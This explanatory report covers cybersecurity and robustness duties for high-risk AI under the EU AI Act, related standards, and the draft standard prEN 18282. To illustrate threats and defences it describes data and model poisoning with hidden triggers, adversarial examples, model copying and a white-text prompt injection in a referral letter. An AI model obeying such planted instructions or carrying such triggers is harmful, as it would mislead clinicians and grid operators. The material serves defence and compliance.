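# Cybersecurity and fault-tolerance requirements for AI systems in EU law, standards and guidelines

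## How EU law and technical standards divide the work

The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act), formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. It bans a few uses of AI, imposes few obligations on most AI systems, and sets its strictest product requirements for high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or a component that keeps a medical device from hurting a patient. Article 15 requires the provider of a high-risk system to make it accurate, robust against errors and faults, and secure against attack. The provider is the person or body that develops or commissions the system and puts it on the market or into service under its own name.

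Article 15 has five paragraphs and sets no test procedure or maximum error rate. A provider who wants to know which attacks to test for, or what a system must do when a sensor fails, must look in European standards, European Commission guidelines, reports by EU agencies and related product laws. These documents differ considerably in legal force, and the European standards that the Commission has requested on robustness and cybersecurity are still unfinished.

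### How a standard acquires legal effect

This arrangement is much older than AI regulation. Since 1985, EU lawmakers have confined product laws to "essential requirements" and left the technical detail to standards, as the European Commission explained in a reply to the European Ombudsman (the office that investigates complaints about EU institutions). The law on lifts, for instance, requires a device that stops the car from falling freely, but leaves the design and testing of that device to engineers on a standards committee.

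Three organisations may write technical standards for the EU: CEN for most products and services, CENELEC for electrical engineering, and ETSI for telecommunications. A standard that one of them writes at the Commission's request to support an EU law is called a harmonised standard.

EN 18286, which covers the quality management that AI providers must have in place, is the first AI Act standard to complete every step from the Commission's request to legal effect. In May 2023, before the Act was final, the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for standards on high-risk AI, and in June 2025 it replaced that request with one fitted to the finished law. A joint committee of the two organisations, JTC 21, drafted the standard. Its experts join through their national standards bodies, which comment and vote on a draft during the public enquiry. CEN and CENELEC adopted EN 18286 on 12 July 2026, according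 to Digital Policy Alert, a tracker of technology regulation, and CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced its publication on 30 July. The Commission then made the required assessment, found that the text reflected the Act, and gave the standard legal effect on 14 October 2026 through an implementing decision in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette.

The legal position of EN 18286 changed between July and October, although its wording stayed the same. Once a standard is cited in the Official Journal, authorities must presume that a product which follows it meets the legal requirements it covers. This is known as the presumption of conformity. In its published answers on AI standards, the European Commission describes it as a shift in the burden of proof, because authorities then have to disprove conformity. Providers do not have to use the standard, but those who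 meet the law some other way must build the case for compliance from scratch.

A standard gives a presumption of conformity only for the requirements it covers. Each cited standard has an annex that matches its clauses to articles of the Act. EN 18286 concerns Article 17, on quality management, so a provider who follows it in full gains no presumption of conformity with the Act's robustness or cybersecurity requirements.

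The Commission can refuse to cite a standard but cannot rewrite it. When it answered the Ombudsman, seven of its officials were non-voting observers in JTC 21, there to explain the law and catch problems early. After citation, the European Parliament or a member state can lodge a formal objection, and the Commission then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the reference.

Organisations outside the legislature therefore write texts that have legal consequences. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, complained to the European Ombudsman that the process is less open than the rule of law requires. It relied on *James Elliott Construction*, a 2016 judgment in which the EU's Court of Justice treated harmonised standards as part of EU law. Teresa Anjinho, the Ombudsman, has since asked the Commission to make the work on AI standards more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission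 asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). The Commission's own plans for the system are mainly to make it faster and involve smaller companies more (EUbusiness, *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness*, 2026).

### Which documents carry weight

A provider preparing for Article 15 will meet six kinds of document. The table ranks them roughly by force.

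| Document | Who issues it | Effect for a provider |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation, such as the AI Act | European Parliament and Council | Binds directly in every member state |
| Harmonised standard cited in the Official Journal | CEN, CENELEC or ETSI, with citation by the Commission | Voluntary, but gives a presumption of conformity |
| Common specification | Commission | Gives a presumption; a provider who departs from it must justify an equivalent solution |
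| Commission guidelines | Commission | Do not bind; show how the Commission reads the law |
| Uncited standard, draft or technical report | European or international standards bodies | No presumption; may help to show good practice |
| Agency report | EU bodies such as ENISA, the cybersecurity agency | No presumption; expert advice |

The order of the second and third rows is debatable. A common specification is a set of technical requirements that the Commission adopts when the standards bodies deliver a standard late or deliver an inadequate one. It puts more pressure on providers than a standard does, because the Act requires a provider who departs from it to justify the departure. It ranks lower here because the Act treats it as a stopgap, which the Commission must repeal once it cites a standard on the same requirements. Under a recital of the Act (one of the numbered explanations before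 the articles), as reproduced by Springlex (2024), the Commission should also consider whether a standard is late because of its technical complexity before adopting common specifications. Standards for AI security could easily be late for that reason.

Guidelines carry less legal weight than harmonised standards. They matter in practice because the Commission and national authorities are likely to follow them, but only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act with binding effect. Codes of practice, which the Act uses for general-purpose AI models, have about the same weight as guidelines. A provider can rely on a code to demonstrate compliance, but it gives no presumption of conformity.

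The titles of documents near the bottom of the table can mislead. JTC 21 is preparing a technical report, StandICT.eu's *Overview and architecture of standards in support of the EU AI Act*. According to its abstract, it will contain neither requirements nor guidance and will not lead to a presumption of conformity, although its title suggests a guide to the whole set of standards. Well-known international standards can mislead too. Many companies already use ISO/IEC 42001, on managing AI within an organisation, but the Commission found that its goals and definitions do not match the quality management that the Act requires, and asked for a new standard instead.

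The documents in the lower rows are still useful. Article 8 of the Act requires providers to take account of the generally acknowledged state of the art when they meet the requirements for high-risk systems. As long as no cited standard covers robustness or cybersecurity, a draft standard or an ENISA report is some of the better evidence of that state of the art, though an authority is free to find it unconvincing.

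### Which systems are high-risk

An AI system can become high-risk by two routes. One is through Annex I of the Act, which lists EU laws for products such as medical devices, toys and lifts. A system is high-risk by this route if it is a product covered by one of those laws, or a safety component of one, and that law requires an outside body to assess the product. For some sectors on the list, including aviation, cars and now machinery, Article 15 does not apply directly, and the sector's own rules have to adopt the substance of its requirements.

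An AI system can also be classified as high-risk if it has a sensitive use listed in Annex III. The list covers biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, hiring, access to essential services, policing, migration and the courts. A provider can avoid this classification by showing that the system poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, but must document that assessment and register the system.

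On either route, whether a system is high-risk depends mainly on the purpose its provider has given it. Under the Commission's draft guidelines, as the legal news site Mondaq summarises them, a system is high-risk under Annex III only if its intended purpose matches a use listed there, and a match makes it high-risk even before anyone has used it.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, gave the AI Act a new definition of "safety component". A component now qualifies if it is intended to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property. Under the recitals, a system that serves only convenience, automation, efficiency or better performance does not have this "safety function". But the definition also covers any component whose failure "endangers the health and safety of persons or property",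 so a tool sold purely to optimise performance could still be a safety component if its failure endangers people. How authorities reconcile the narrow recital with this broader part of the definition will determine whether quite a few industrial systems have to meet Article 15.

Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets the legal requirements. Providers of Annex III systems nearly always do this assessment themselves, and only biometric systems can require an outside body. The standards therefore matter more than they would under a law with routine inspections, because for most of these systems only the provider interprets Article 15 before the system goes on sale.

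### Faults and attacks

Writers often confuse three terms: robustness, fault tolerance and cybersecurity. In the AI Act, robustness is resilience to errors, faults and inconsistencies that arise without an attacker. Fault tolerance is an engineering term for a system's ability to keep working, or to stop safely, when part of it fails. Cybersecurity, as Article 15 of the Act uses the term, is resilience to unauthorised third parties who try to change a system's use, outputs or performance.

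For an AI system that looks for tumours in chest X-rays, robustness means still finding them when an ageing detector adds speckle to the images. Fault tolerance means that if the server running the model crashes, a backup takes over, or the software stops and alerts the radiologist instead of reporting a clear scan. Cybersecurity means that if someone breaks into the image archive and alters a scan, the system detects the tampering.

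The same disturbance can fall under either robustness or cybersecurity, depending on its cause. Speckle in an image, for example, may come from a worn detector or from an attacker who computed which pixels to change. A system can pass a thorough noise test and still fail against a modest attack, because random noise seldom hits the worst combination of pixels, while an attacker searches for it.

Some attacks work only because a system learns from data or follows instructions in ordinary language. The X-ray system can illustrate each of them.

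- Data poisoning manipulates the data from which a model learns. An attacker slips mislabelled scans into the training set, and the model learns to overlook one type of tumour.
- Model poisoning manipulates a pre-trained component. The provider builds on an image model from the internet, in which somebody has hidden a trigger that makes any scan with a certain mark come out healthy.
- An adversarial example is an input designed to make a finished model err, and its use is also called model evasion. The attacker changes a few pixels, invisibly to a doctor, and the tumour disappears from the result.
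- A confidentiality attack extracts protected information. By sending the system many scans and studying its answers, an outsider works out whether a particular patient's image was in the training data, or builds a copy of the model.
- Prompt injection puts instructions into a model's input to change its behaviour against its intended use. If the hospital adds a language model to summarise referral letters, a letter could carry a line in white type that orders the model to mark the patient as urgent.

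Article 15 names all of these except prompt injection, which became a pressing problem only with the spread of systems built on language models.

### When the rules apply, and which standards are ready

The original Act would have applied the requirements to Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 and to Annex I systems a year later. Largely because the standards were late, the Digital Omnibus postponed these dates to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems. The new dates are fixed, so the requirements will apply even if the standards are late again, unless lawmakers amend the Act a second time.

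The amending regulation is dated 8 July 2026. It appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated on 21 October 2026, gives the adoption date as 29 May. That cannot be right, because the regulation's final text (European Union, 2026) dates the Parliament's position to 16 June and the Council's decision to 29 June.

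If a provider lawfully sells even one unit of a given type and model before the relevant date, later units of the same type and model can stay on the market without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design does not change significantly. A hospital could therefore buy a new unit of an older X-ray system in 2029 that never had to satisfy Article 15. The rule also gives providers a reason to leave old designs unchanged, even though those designs most need security work. It is not obvious from the recital whether retraining a model counts as a significant change.

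In October 2026, European Parliament Research counted one finished harmonised standard for the AI Act, EN 18286, with all the others still in development. (Its briefing gives October as the month of publication, but the standard was published in July and cited in the Official Journal in October.) Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's standards authorities, lists 18 published JTC 21 documents and 35 in development as of July 2026. But the 18 include a technical report on environmentally sustainable AI and a standard on the competence of AI ethicists, and following documents like these does not improve a provider's legal position under the Act.

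The same data sheet lists the main draft standards, which carry the prefix "prEN". They cover risk management, logging, transparency, human oversight, bias, dataset quality, conformity assessment and cybersecurity (prEN 18282). The Commission's request also includes robustness. There is not yet a standard that a provider could follow to be presumed to comply with the parts of Article 15 on faults and attacks.

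## What Article 15 of the AI Act requires

Until the Commission cites a standard on faults and attacks, providers have to work from the text of Article 15. The European Commission's *Article 15*, a page on its help site for the Act, prints all five paragraphs in under 400 words, many of which loosen the obligations that the others create.

A hypothetical example shows what the paragraphs mean in practice. A software company sells a regional electricity grid operator an AI system that forecasts each district's power demand over the next few hours and opens and closes switches to keep lines from overloading. An overloaded line heats up and sags, and it can start a fire if it touches a tree. Control room staff can overrule the system, but they do not approve each switching operation in advance. The software company is the provider. The grid operator is the deployer, the Act's word for an organisation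 that uses an AI system in its work.

### Why the grid system is high-risk

Annex III covers AI systems that serve as safety components in the supply of electricity. A component meets the definition of a safety component if its purpose is protective or if its failure would cause danger.

The failure test is older than the 2026 amendment, the Digital Omnibus, since the Florence School of Regulation's *The AI Act in the electricity sector* quotes it and was written before the Omnibus took effect. The text of the Omnibus that the European Union published in July 2026 defines the safety function more closely and adds three paragraphs to Article 6, two of which are relevant to the grid system. Paragraph 1a turns the recital's exclusion of tools for mere convenience or optimisation into a binding rule. Paragraph 1b restores coverage of any system whose failure would endanger health and safety,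 "notwithstanding" paragraph 1a, so the failure test takes precedence when the two conflict. The narrower recital does not change that, because a recital helps courts to interpret an article but cannot override it.

The grid system meets both tests: its purpose includes preventing overloads, and a wrong switching could cause one.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (May 2026), which predate the amendment, interpret "safety component" more narrowly. They focus mainly on whether a component itself protects the infrastructure, and count it as a safety component only if it performs one of six safety functions, such as detecting dangerous situations or limiting physical harm. The grid system would still qualify, since it limits harm by controlling the lines. But the draft excludes a system that forecasts grid imbalances at 15-minute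 intervals because any link to harm is indirect, even though the Commission concedes that the system's errors could affect grid stability. This exclusion is hard to reconcile with paragraph 1b if the instability could hurt someone.

A system that only forecasts demand is also out of scope under the draft. But the provider of the grid system cannot split the product in two and apply Article 15 only to the switching half, because the Commission would assess AI systems that jointly serve a high-risk purpose as one system.

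Other distinctions in the draft are harder to follow. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* help page repeats the draft's electricity examples. A system that detects anomalies in grid data to support decisions on load distribution or shutdowns is high-risk. But a system that warns the control room of a coming outage, so that staff can switch loads, is not high-risk, because it is one precaution among several and does not act by itself. A single product could easily do both jobs in a real control room.

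The draft also makes classification depend on the customer, because the grid operator must be one that its government has identified as critical under the Critical Entities Resilience Directive, an EU law on protecting essential services. Operators do not have to disclose this status to providers. The European Commission answers that a provider can comply anyway, or the operator can require compliance in the contract without giving the reason.

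Under the draft, a provider deciding whether its AI system is a safety component should also consider whether a redundant system would prevent the harm if the AI failed. Most grids have protection relays, which disconnect a line when the current gets too high. A provider with good enough relays around its product might argue that the product is not a safety component and is therefore not subject to Article 15, which suggests backups. The example assumes that the operator is a critical entity and that the relays cannot protect against every dangerous switching operation. For instance, when a relay disconnects an overloaded line, the load moves to neighbouring lines and may overload them.

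An AI system that only monitors the grid's computer network for intruders falls outside Annex III, because the Act does not treat cybersecurity components as safety components. Article 15 therefore does not require such a system to withstand attacks.

### Which words oblige and which qualify

| Part of Article 15 | What it makes compulsory | What softens it |
|---|---|---|
| Paragraph 1 | Systems "shall" reach a level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and perform consistently | The level is an "appropriate" one |
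| Paragraph 2 | The Commission "shall" encourage benchmarks and measurement methods | "As appropriate" |
| Paragraph 3 | Providers "shall" declare accuracy levels and metrics | Nothing |
| Paragraph 4, faults | Systems "shall" be resilient to errors, faults and inconsistencies, through technical and organisational measures | "As resilient as possible" |
| Paragraph 4, redundancy | Nothing | Redundancy "may" be the means, and "may" include backup or fail-safe plans |
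| Paragraph 4, feedback loops | Systems that keep learning "shall" eliminate or reduce the risk | "As far as possible" |
| Paragraph 5, attacks in general | Systems "shall" be resilient against unauthorised third parties | Solutions are "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks" |
| Paragraph 5, AI-specific threats | Solutions "shall" include measures against five kinds of threat | "Where appropriate" |

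### Accuracy and the appropriate level

Recital 74 ties the appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity to the system's intended purpose and the generally acknowledged state of the art. The same level of accuracy can therefore be acceptable for one use and unacceptable for another. If the grid system underestimates demand by 3%, the error causes an overload on a line running at 98% of its capacity but has no effect on one running at half.

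Paragraph 1 also requires the system to perform consistently throughout its lifecycle. A forecasting model can get worse even if no one alters it, because conditions change after training. If thousands of households in one district start charging electric cars at seven in the evening, a model trained on data from earlier years will miss the new peak. The duty applies to design and development, so the provider has to plan for such changes before the sale. Article 15 does not specify how much decline is tolerable.

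Paragraph 2 applies to the Commission, not the grid provider. The Commission is to work on benchmarks with specialists in measurement and benchmarking, and recital 74 adds international partners. The paragraph covers accuracy, robustness and other performance metrics, but not cybersecurity. The provider's duties apply even before the benchmarks exist, so until then it has to choose its own measures and justify them.

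That choice affects the declaration under paragraph 3. The provider must declare accuracy but does not have to reach a minimum level, and a flattering metric can hide a serious weakness. A forecast with an average error of 2% over a year can still be off by 15% on the coldest evenings, when the lines are most heavily loaded. Under Recital 74, providers should avoid misleading statements, which for this product would mean declaring the error at peak load as well as the average. Because a good forecast does not guarantee a good switching decision, the provider also needs a separate measure for the switching, such as the share of simulated switchings after which every line stays within its limit.

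### Faults and feedback loops

Paragraph 4 requires high-risk AI systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies within the system or its environment, especially those arising from interaction with people or other systems. Providers do not have to guarantee perfection. Read literally, though, this standard is stricter than the "appropriate level" in paragraph 1, because a provider can nearly always add another safeguard and the text does not mention cost.

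The grid system depends on thousands of sensors. If one breaks and reports freezing weather in July, the system should notice that the reading contradicts those from neighbouring stations and ignore it, rather than prepare for a surge in heating demand. It should also cope with a lost connection to a substation, and with a technician who moves a switch by hand without recording it. A technical fix alone is not enough for that last case. The paragraph also requires organisational measures, such as a rule that crews report manual switching and a daily check of recorded switch positions against the real ones.

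Recital 75 describes fail-safe plans as mechanisms that let a system safely interrupt its operation when something is abnormal or the system goes outside its set boundaries. Stopping is not always safe in an electricity grid, where opening every switch would black out the region. A better plan might leave the switches where they are, alert the control room and block further automatic commands until someone takes over, but that fails if demand is rising quickly and nobody responds. The provider has to work out which state is safe in each situation, and Article 15 gives no guidance on this.

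Redundancy also has limits. A second server running the same model keeps the system going if the first one crashes, but it does not prevent a bad forecast, because both servers will produce the same one.

The rule on feedback loops applies to systems that keep learning after they go on the market. The Act describes a feedback loop as possibly biased outputs influencing the input for future operations. Suppose the grid system predicts that line A will overload on winter evenings and always moves some of its load to line B. After a year, the records contain no overloads on line A. A model that learns from those records may predict that line A needs no relief and stop moving the load, causing the overload that its earlier decisions had prevented. One remedy is to record every intervention and train the model on customers' consumption rather than on the flows its own switching produced.

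Article 15 is less clear about a model that stays fixed in operation but is retrained by the provider once a year with data from the grid. The same feedback loop exists, but it runs more slowly. A provider could argue that such a system does not "continue to learn", but the general duties of resilience and consistent performance would still apply.

### Attacks

Paragraph 5 begins with a broad duty: a system must resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to change its use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. Recital 76 makes clear that this includes ordinary computer security, because attackers can target AI-specific assets, such as training data and models, or the system's other digital assets and underlying infrastructure. For the grid system, the duty covers someone who steals a password and sends commands straight to the switches, as well as someone who manipulates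 the model.

The paragraph then lists the AI-specific threats: data poisoning, model poisoning, adversarial examples, confidentiality attacks and "model flaws". The last item is odd in a list of attacks because a flaw may exist without an attacker, and the Act does not define the term. Where appropriate, the measures must "prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for" these threats.

Article 15(5) requires, where appropriate, measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for data poisoning, which can involve a lot of work. For example, an attacker could take over several thousand smart meters and make them report slightly low consumption every evening, so that the next version of a demand-forecasting model underestimates peak demand.

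- To prevent this, the provider can require each meter to prove its identity and can encrypt its reports.
- To detect it, the system can compare the sum of the meters with the power measured at the substation.
- To respond, the provider stops retraining and quarantines the suspect data.
- To resolve the problem, it removes the false readings and retrains the model, or goes back to an older version.
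- To control the damage in the meantime, a fixed rule outside the model can block any switching that would bring a line too close to its limit.

The other threats require different measures. A ready-made weather model inside the product may contain a hidden trigger, so the provider needs to know where the model came from and test it. Small changes to live sensor readings could make the system switch incorrectly, so the provider should deliberately search for changes that have this effect. An outsider who queries the system often enough might learn when particular households are at home, or build a copy of the system to practise an attack on.

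Recitals 77 and 78 cover the overlap with the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's general law on the security of digital products. Compliance with that Act can count as compliance with Article 15's cybersecurity requirements, but not with its accuracy and robustness requirements. Under Recital 78, the Commission is also to work with ENISA on the security of AI.

### How providers have to prove compliance

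Because Article 15 contains no thresholds, much depends on the articles that require a provider to document its choices and test them. The most important is Article 9, which requires a risk management process throughout the system's life. The provider must identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks, reduce them, and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. It must also test the system before sale against metrics and probabilistic thresholds fixed in advance. These thresholds turn the "appropriate level" into a number. The grid provider might decide that no more than one switching operation in 100,000 may overload a line. The provider chooses this limit itself, but because it must do so before testing, it cannot quietly relax the limit after a disappointing result.

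Article 11 requires technical documentation that demonstrates compliance. Annex IV lists its contents, which include the metrics for accuracy and robustness, signed and dated test reports, the cybersecurity measures, and an explanation of why the performance metrics suit the system. A provider that does not apply harmonised standards must describe the solutions it used instead. If the grid system will keep learning after sale, the provider can describe the planned changes in advance. Changes within that description do not count as a substantial modification, which would require a new conformity assessment. Small companies may use a simplified form. The Digital Omnibus extended this option to "small mid-caps", firms just above the usual size limits for small and medium-sized enterprises.

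Article 12 requires that the system be able to record events automatically. Good logs would let an investigator tell whether a switching error came from a broken sensor, a false reading or the model itself. Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and at least six months. An attacker could take longer than that to poison the meter data, so six months looks short for this product.

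Article 13, on the instructions for use, requires more than the declaration in Article 15. The instructions must give the levels of robustness and cybersecurity that the provider tested and that the deployer can expect, along with known circumstances that could lower them. The grid operator should therefore learn, for example, that the provider tested the system with up to 5% of sensor readings missing and that the system's behaviour when more are missing is unknown.

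Article 17 requires providers to build these requirements into written procedures, which cover testing before, during and after development and the work that follows a sale. Smaller firms may scale the procedures to their size, but they must maintain the rigour and level of protection that the Act requires.

Article 72 obliges the provider to collect and analyse data on how the system performs after it is sold. This is the main check on whether its performance declines. The Digital Omnibus dropped the planned compulsory template for this monitoring. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance with a voluntary template, three months before the duties begin for Annex III systems.

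Article 73 covers serious incidents, which include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, and "serious and irreversible" disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider must normally report an incident within 15 days of becoming aware of it, within ten if someone has died, and within two if critical infrastructure is disrupted in this way. It is debatable whether a blackout that ends after four hours is irreversible, so the grid provider may not know at first which deadline applies. An attack that the system repels causes no such harm, so the article does not require the provider to report it. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, notes that the Commission has issued draft guidance and a reporting template, and that the reporting duty starts on the same staggered dates as the requirements.

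### Fines and supervision

Mondaq's *The EU AI Act*, an article for energy executives, gives the maximum fine for breaching Article 15 as €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the maximum is the lower of the two, and the Digital Omnibus extended this rule to small mid-caps. A small mid-cap with a turnover of €100 million therefore risks a fine of at most €3 million, while a subsidiary of a big group would face a maximum of at least €15 million. Giving an authority incorrect or misleading information carries a separate fine of up to €7.5 million or 1% of turnover.

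A national authority would supervise the grid provider. The Digital Omnibus put the Commission's AI Office solely in charge of many systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, but excluded those used in critical infrastructure. Several national authorities may therefore have to decide what "appropriate" means for the same product.

### The missing guidelines

The Commission has a duty to reduce that uncertainty by developing guidelines on applying Articles 8 to 15, but no deadline for doing so (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 96*). In late 2025 the AI Office told governments that it would separate this guidance from the guidance on classification, according to MLex's *EU Commission splits AI Act's guidelines on high-risk systems*. The Commission then promised guidelines on the high-risk requirements during 2026 in *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with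 clear guidelines*.

By early December 2026 the Commission had apparently not published even draft guidelines on applying Article 15, so there is no official view on which attacks a provider must test for, how resilient a system must be to count as "as resilient as possible", or when a backup is required. Guidelines would not bind a court, but Article 99 requires member states to take them into account when setting their rules on penalties, so they could affect the penalties for non-compliance.

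The classification guidelines are further along, but they only help a provider work out whether Article 15 applies. Consultation on the draft closed on 23 July 2026, four days before the new definition of a safety component took effect. The Florence School of Regulation expected the final version by the end of the year.

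## The draft European standard on AI cybersecurity

Article 15(5) names five threats to AI systems but not the measures that a provider should take against them. JTC 21, the joint committee of CEN and CENELEC, has drafted a standard to fill this gap, prEN 18282, "Cybersecurity specifications for AI Systems". Work began on 2 October 2024, according to the German standards body DIN's project page *Artificial intelligence*, and the draft entered public enquiry in May 2026.

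Most of the text is not freely available. A public preview, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), contains the table of contents, introduction, scope and some of the definitions. The catalogue entry, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence*, adds eleven more definitions. The requirements fill about 25 pages of the paid version, which DIN sells for at least €149.80. The headings show the order of the procedure and the topics it covers, but not what a provider must do at each step.

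### The procedure

After a general clause on the framework and its required outcomes, the draft takes the provider through seven steps.

1. **Circumstances and assets (clause 6).** The provider describes where and how the system operates and which parts of it need protection. An annex lists AI-specific assets. It is "normative", which means that it belongs to the requirements.
2. **Vulnerabilities (clause 7).** These are weaknesses that an attacker could exploit. They can lie in the model or in the way an organisation configures and uses it.
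3. **Threats (clause 8).** The provider works out which attacks are relevant to the system.
4. **Risks (clause 9).** A risk arises when a threat can exploit a vulnerability. The provider weighs the possible loss against its probability, decides which risks are acceptable, and feeds the result into the system's overall risk management.
5. **Measures (clause 10).** The provider selects and implements defences.
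6. **Testing (clause 11).** Separate subclauses cover poisoning, adversarial inputs, confidentiality, exploitation of the model or algorithm, and red-team exercises, in which testers play the attacker. Another deals with "life cycle triggers", presumably events such as retraining after which the provider must test again.
7. **Documentation (clause 12).** The provider records the results of every earlier step and writes the security part of the instructions for use.

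The first four steps matter because Article 15(5) requires measures against AI-specific threats only "where appropriate". Without a procedure, a provider could ignore model poisoning and assert that measures against it were inappropriate. A provider following the draft would have to reach that conclusion through a documented analysis, which an authority could check.

Some of the definitions could cause errors in that analysis. The draft defines a cybersecurity risk in terms of loss or disruption, and a note to the definition mentions "harm to an organization", but the AI Act addresses harm to people's health, safety and fundamental rights. A provider that counted only the grid operator's losses would overlook a fire next to an overloaded line. The introduction mentions harm to safety, health and fundamental rights, so the drafters probably did not intend this reading, but the definition should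 be clearer.

### Five threats and five functions

Clause 10 is the core of the draft. For each of the five threats in Article 15(5), it has a subclause on each of the five functions that the Act lists: prevent, detect, respond, resolve and control. The 25 subclauses average about half a page each. The table gives examples of what they could contain for the grid system, the AI product that forecasts demand and switches power lines. The examples do not come from the draft.

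| Threat | Prevent | Detect | Respond | Resolve | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Authenticate sensors | Compare readings with independent measurements | Stop retraining | Remove false data and retrain | Enforce load limits outside the model |
| Model poisoning | Accept only signed components | Search for hidden triggers | Disconnect the component | Replace it with a clean one | Give the component no direct access to switches |
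| Evasion | Train on manipulated inputs | Flag readings that contradict each other | Hand over to the control room | Retrain against the new attack | Cap the number of automatic switchings per hour |
| Confidentiality attacks | Add noise during training | Look for unusual query patterns | Suspend the account | Close the leak and replace exposed credentials | Return less detailed answers |
| Model flaws | Review the design | Test extreme inputs | Switch off the affected function | Correct the model | Reject implausible outputs |

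The free previews define only two of the functions, "detect" and "control". Detecting means identifying an attack or attempted attack. Controlling means limiting the consequences over time so that the system can keep running at an acceptable level of risk. The document defines "respond" and "resolve" later. A natural reading is that responding deals with the immediate emergency and resolving removes its cause.

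Although the scope clause repeats Article 15(5) almost word for word, the draft's definitions change the meaning of several terms. The Act describes data poisoning as manipulation of the training data. The draft's definition also covers data that a finished model uses while running, including documents it retrieves. In the grid system, false sensor readings could therefore count as data poisoning even if the model is never trained on them.

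The draft also broadens the meaning of model poisoning. The Act mentions only pre-trained components used in training, while the draft also covers direct changes to a model's parameters, architecture or training process. The draft would therefore cover an intruder's edits to the finished forecasting model.

The draft's definition of an adversarial example, by contrast, is narrower than the Act's. The Act includes any input designed to make the model err, but the draft requires a "small perturbation" of a normal input. This excludes an attack that replaces a sensor's whole output with a recording from last summer, because the change is large. The draft's definition of model evasion is broad enough to include that attack, so the narrower term may cause few problems in practice.

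In a confidentiality attack, according to the draft, an attacker might extract training data, model parameters or proprietary details such as a system prompt (the standing instructions a developer gives a language model). The draft also defines "model flaw", which the Act does not, as a weakness in a model's design, architecture, configuration or implementation "that is exploited" to compromise the system. But a note adds that flaws exist independently of attacks. The note makes more sense, because a provider ought to fix a flaw before anyone exploits it.

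The draft is also inconsistent about attackers. Its introduction refers to unauthorised third parties, as Article 15(5) does, but its definition of cybersecurity refers to "malicious third parties", a phrase taken from recital 76. A hobbyist who feeds false readings into a live grid out of curiosity is unauthorised but arguably not malicious. Article 15 covers that person whether or not they are malicious, and a standard cannot narrow the law's scope.

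### Typical defences

Security engineers have published many defences against these threats. The five below are well known, though the draft may not require any of them.

A provider can defend against **data poisoning** by training one model with a suspect batch of data and another without it, then comparing both on trusted data. If the model trained with the batch performs worse, the provider discards the batch. This works poorly against an attacker who adds a little false data to every batch, because no single batch does noticeable harm.

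The supplier of a pre-trained component can sign it digitally to protect against **model poisoning**. The provider checks the signature before loading the file, and the check fails if the file has changed since it was signed. The check does not detect poisoning that happened before signing. The draft also defines an attack in which malicious code runs as soon as a system loads a model file. A file format that stores only numbers and no executable code prevents most of these attacks.

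The usual defence against **evasion** is adversarial training. For each training example *x* with correct answer *y*, the provider searches for the small change *δ* that increases the model's error *L* the most, and then adjusts the model's parameters *θ* to reduce that error:

min over *θ* of the average of [ max over ‖*δ*‖ ≤ *ε* of *L*(*θ*, *x* + *δ*, *y*) ]

The limit *ε* is the largest change that the provider trains against. A model that withstands changes of 2% in its sensor readings may still fail at 5%. This training also often makes a model somewhat less accurate on ordinary inputs.

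Differential privacy is one defence against **confidentiality attacks**. During training, the provider caps the influence of each household's data and adds random noise. In its basic form, the method guarantees that including one household's data makes no training result more than *e*^*ε* times as likely (this *ε* measures privacy loss and is unrelated to the one above). With *ε* = 1, the factor is about 2.7, so an outsider who studies the model learns little about any one household. Differential privacy does not stop someone from copying the model through repeated queries, which requires other measures, such as a query limit.

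To find **model flaws**, the provider can write down rules that a sound model should satisfy and search for violations. In a region with electric heating, for instance, forecast demand should not fall when the temperature drops from −5 to −10 degrees and everything else stays the same. A model that breaks this rule may have been trained on too few very cold days.

### What the draft leaves out

The draft excludes conventional IT security from its scope, treating it as necessary but leaving it to other standards and established practice. Article 15(5) of the Act does cover it, so a stolen password, for example, falls under the Act but probably not under prEN 18282. Even if the Commission cites the finished standard, a provider who follows it may therefore gain a presumption of conformity with only part of Article 15(5). An annex that matches the draft's clauses to the Act should settle this,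 but the free previews don't include it.

The draft has no normative references, so it does not require compliance with any other standard. This makes it easier to use by itself, but it also allows a provider to follow prEN 18282 in full without applying a general security standard such as ISO/IEC 27001, or the separate baseline for AI in ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI)* (2026). An annex recommends organisational controls, including an information security management system, but does not require them.

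A provider may also depart from specific techniques that are "not reasonably attainable", provided that it justifies its alternative measures in the technical documentation. Some flexibility is sensible, because some techniques are impossible for some providers. Adversarial training, for example, requires access to a model's parameters, so a provider that rents a model from another company cannot do it. It is harder to decide whether a technique is unattainable or only expensive. Most providers of Annex III systems assess their own conformity, so they would also be the first to judge whether their own justifications are adequate.

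The legal weight of this permission is unclear. It appears among four principles in the introduction, and a standard's introduction does not normally contain requirements. If the operative clauses do not repeat it, an authority could argue that a provider relying on an alternative has not followed the standard and therefore has no presumption of conformity on that point.

Another principle is that nobody can eliminate every cybersecurity risk, so the draft does not guarantee protection against all attacks. This is consistent with Article 15, which requires an "appropriate" level of security.

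### How objective are the criteria?

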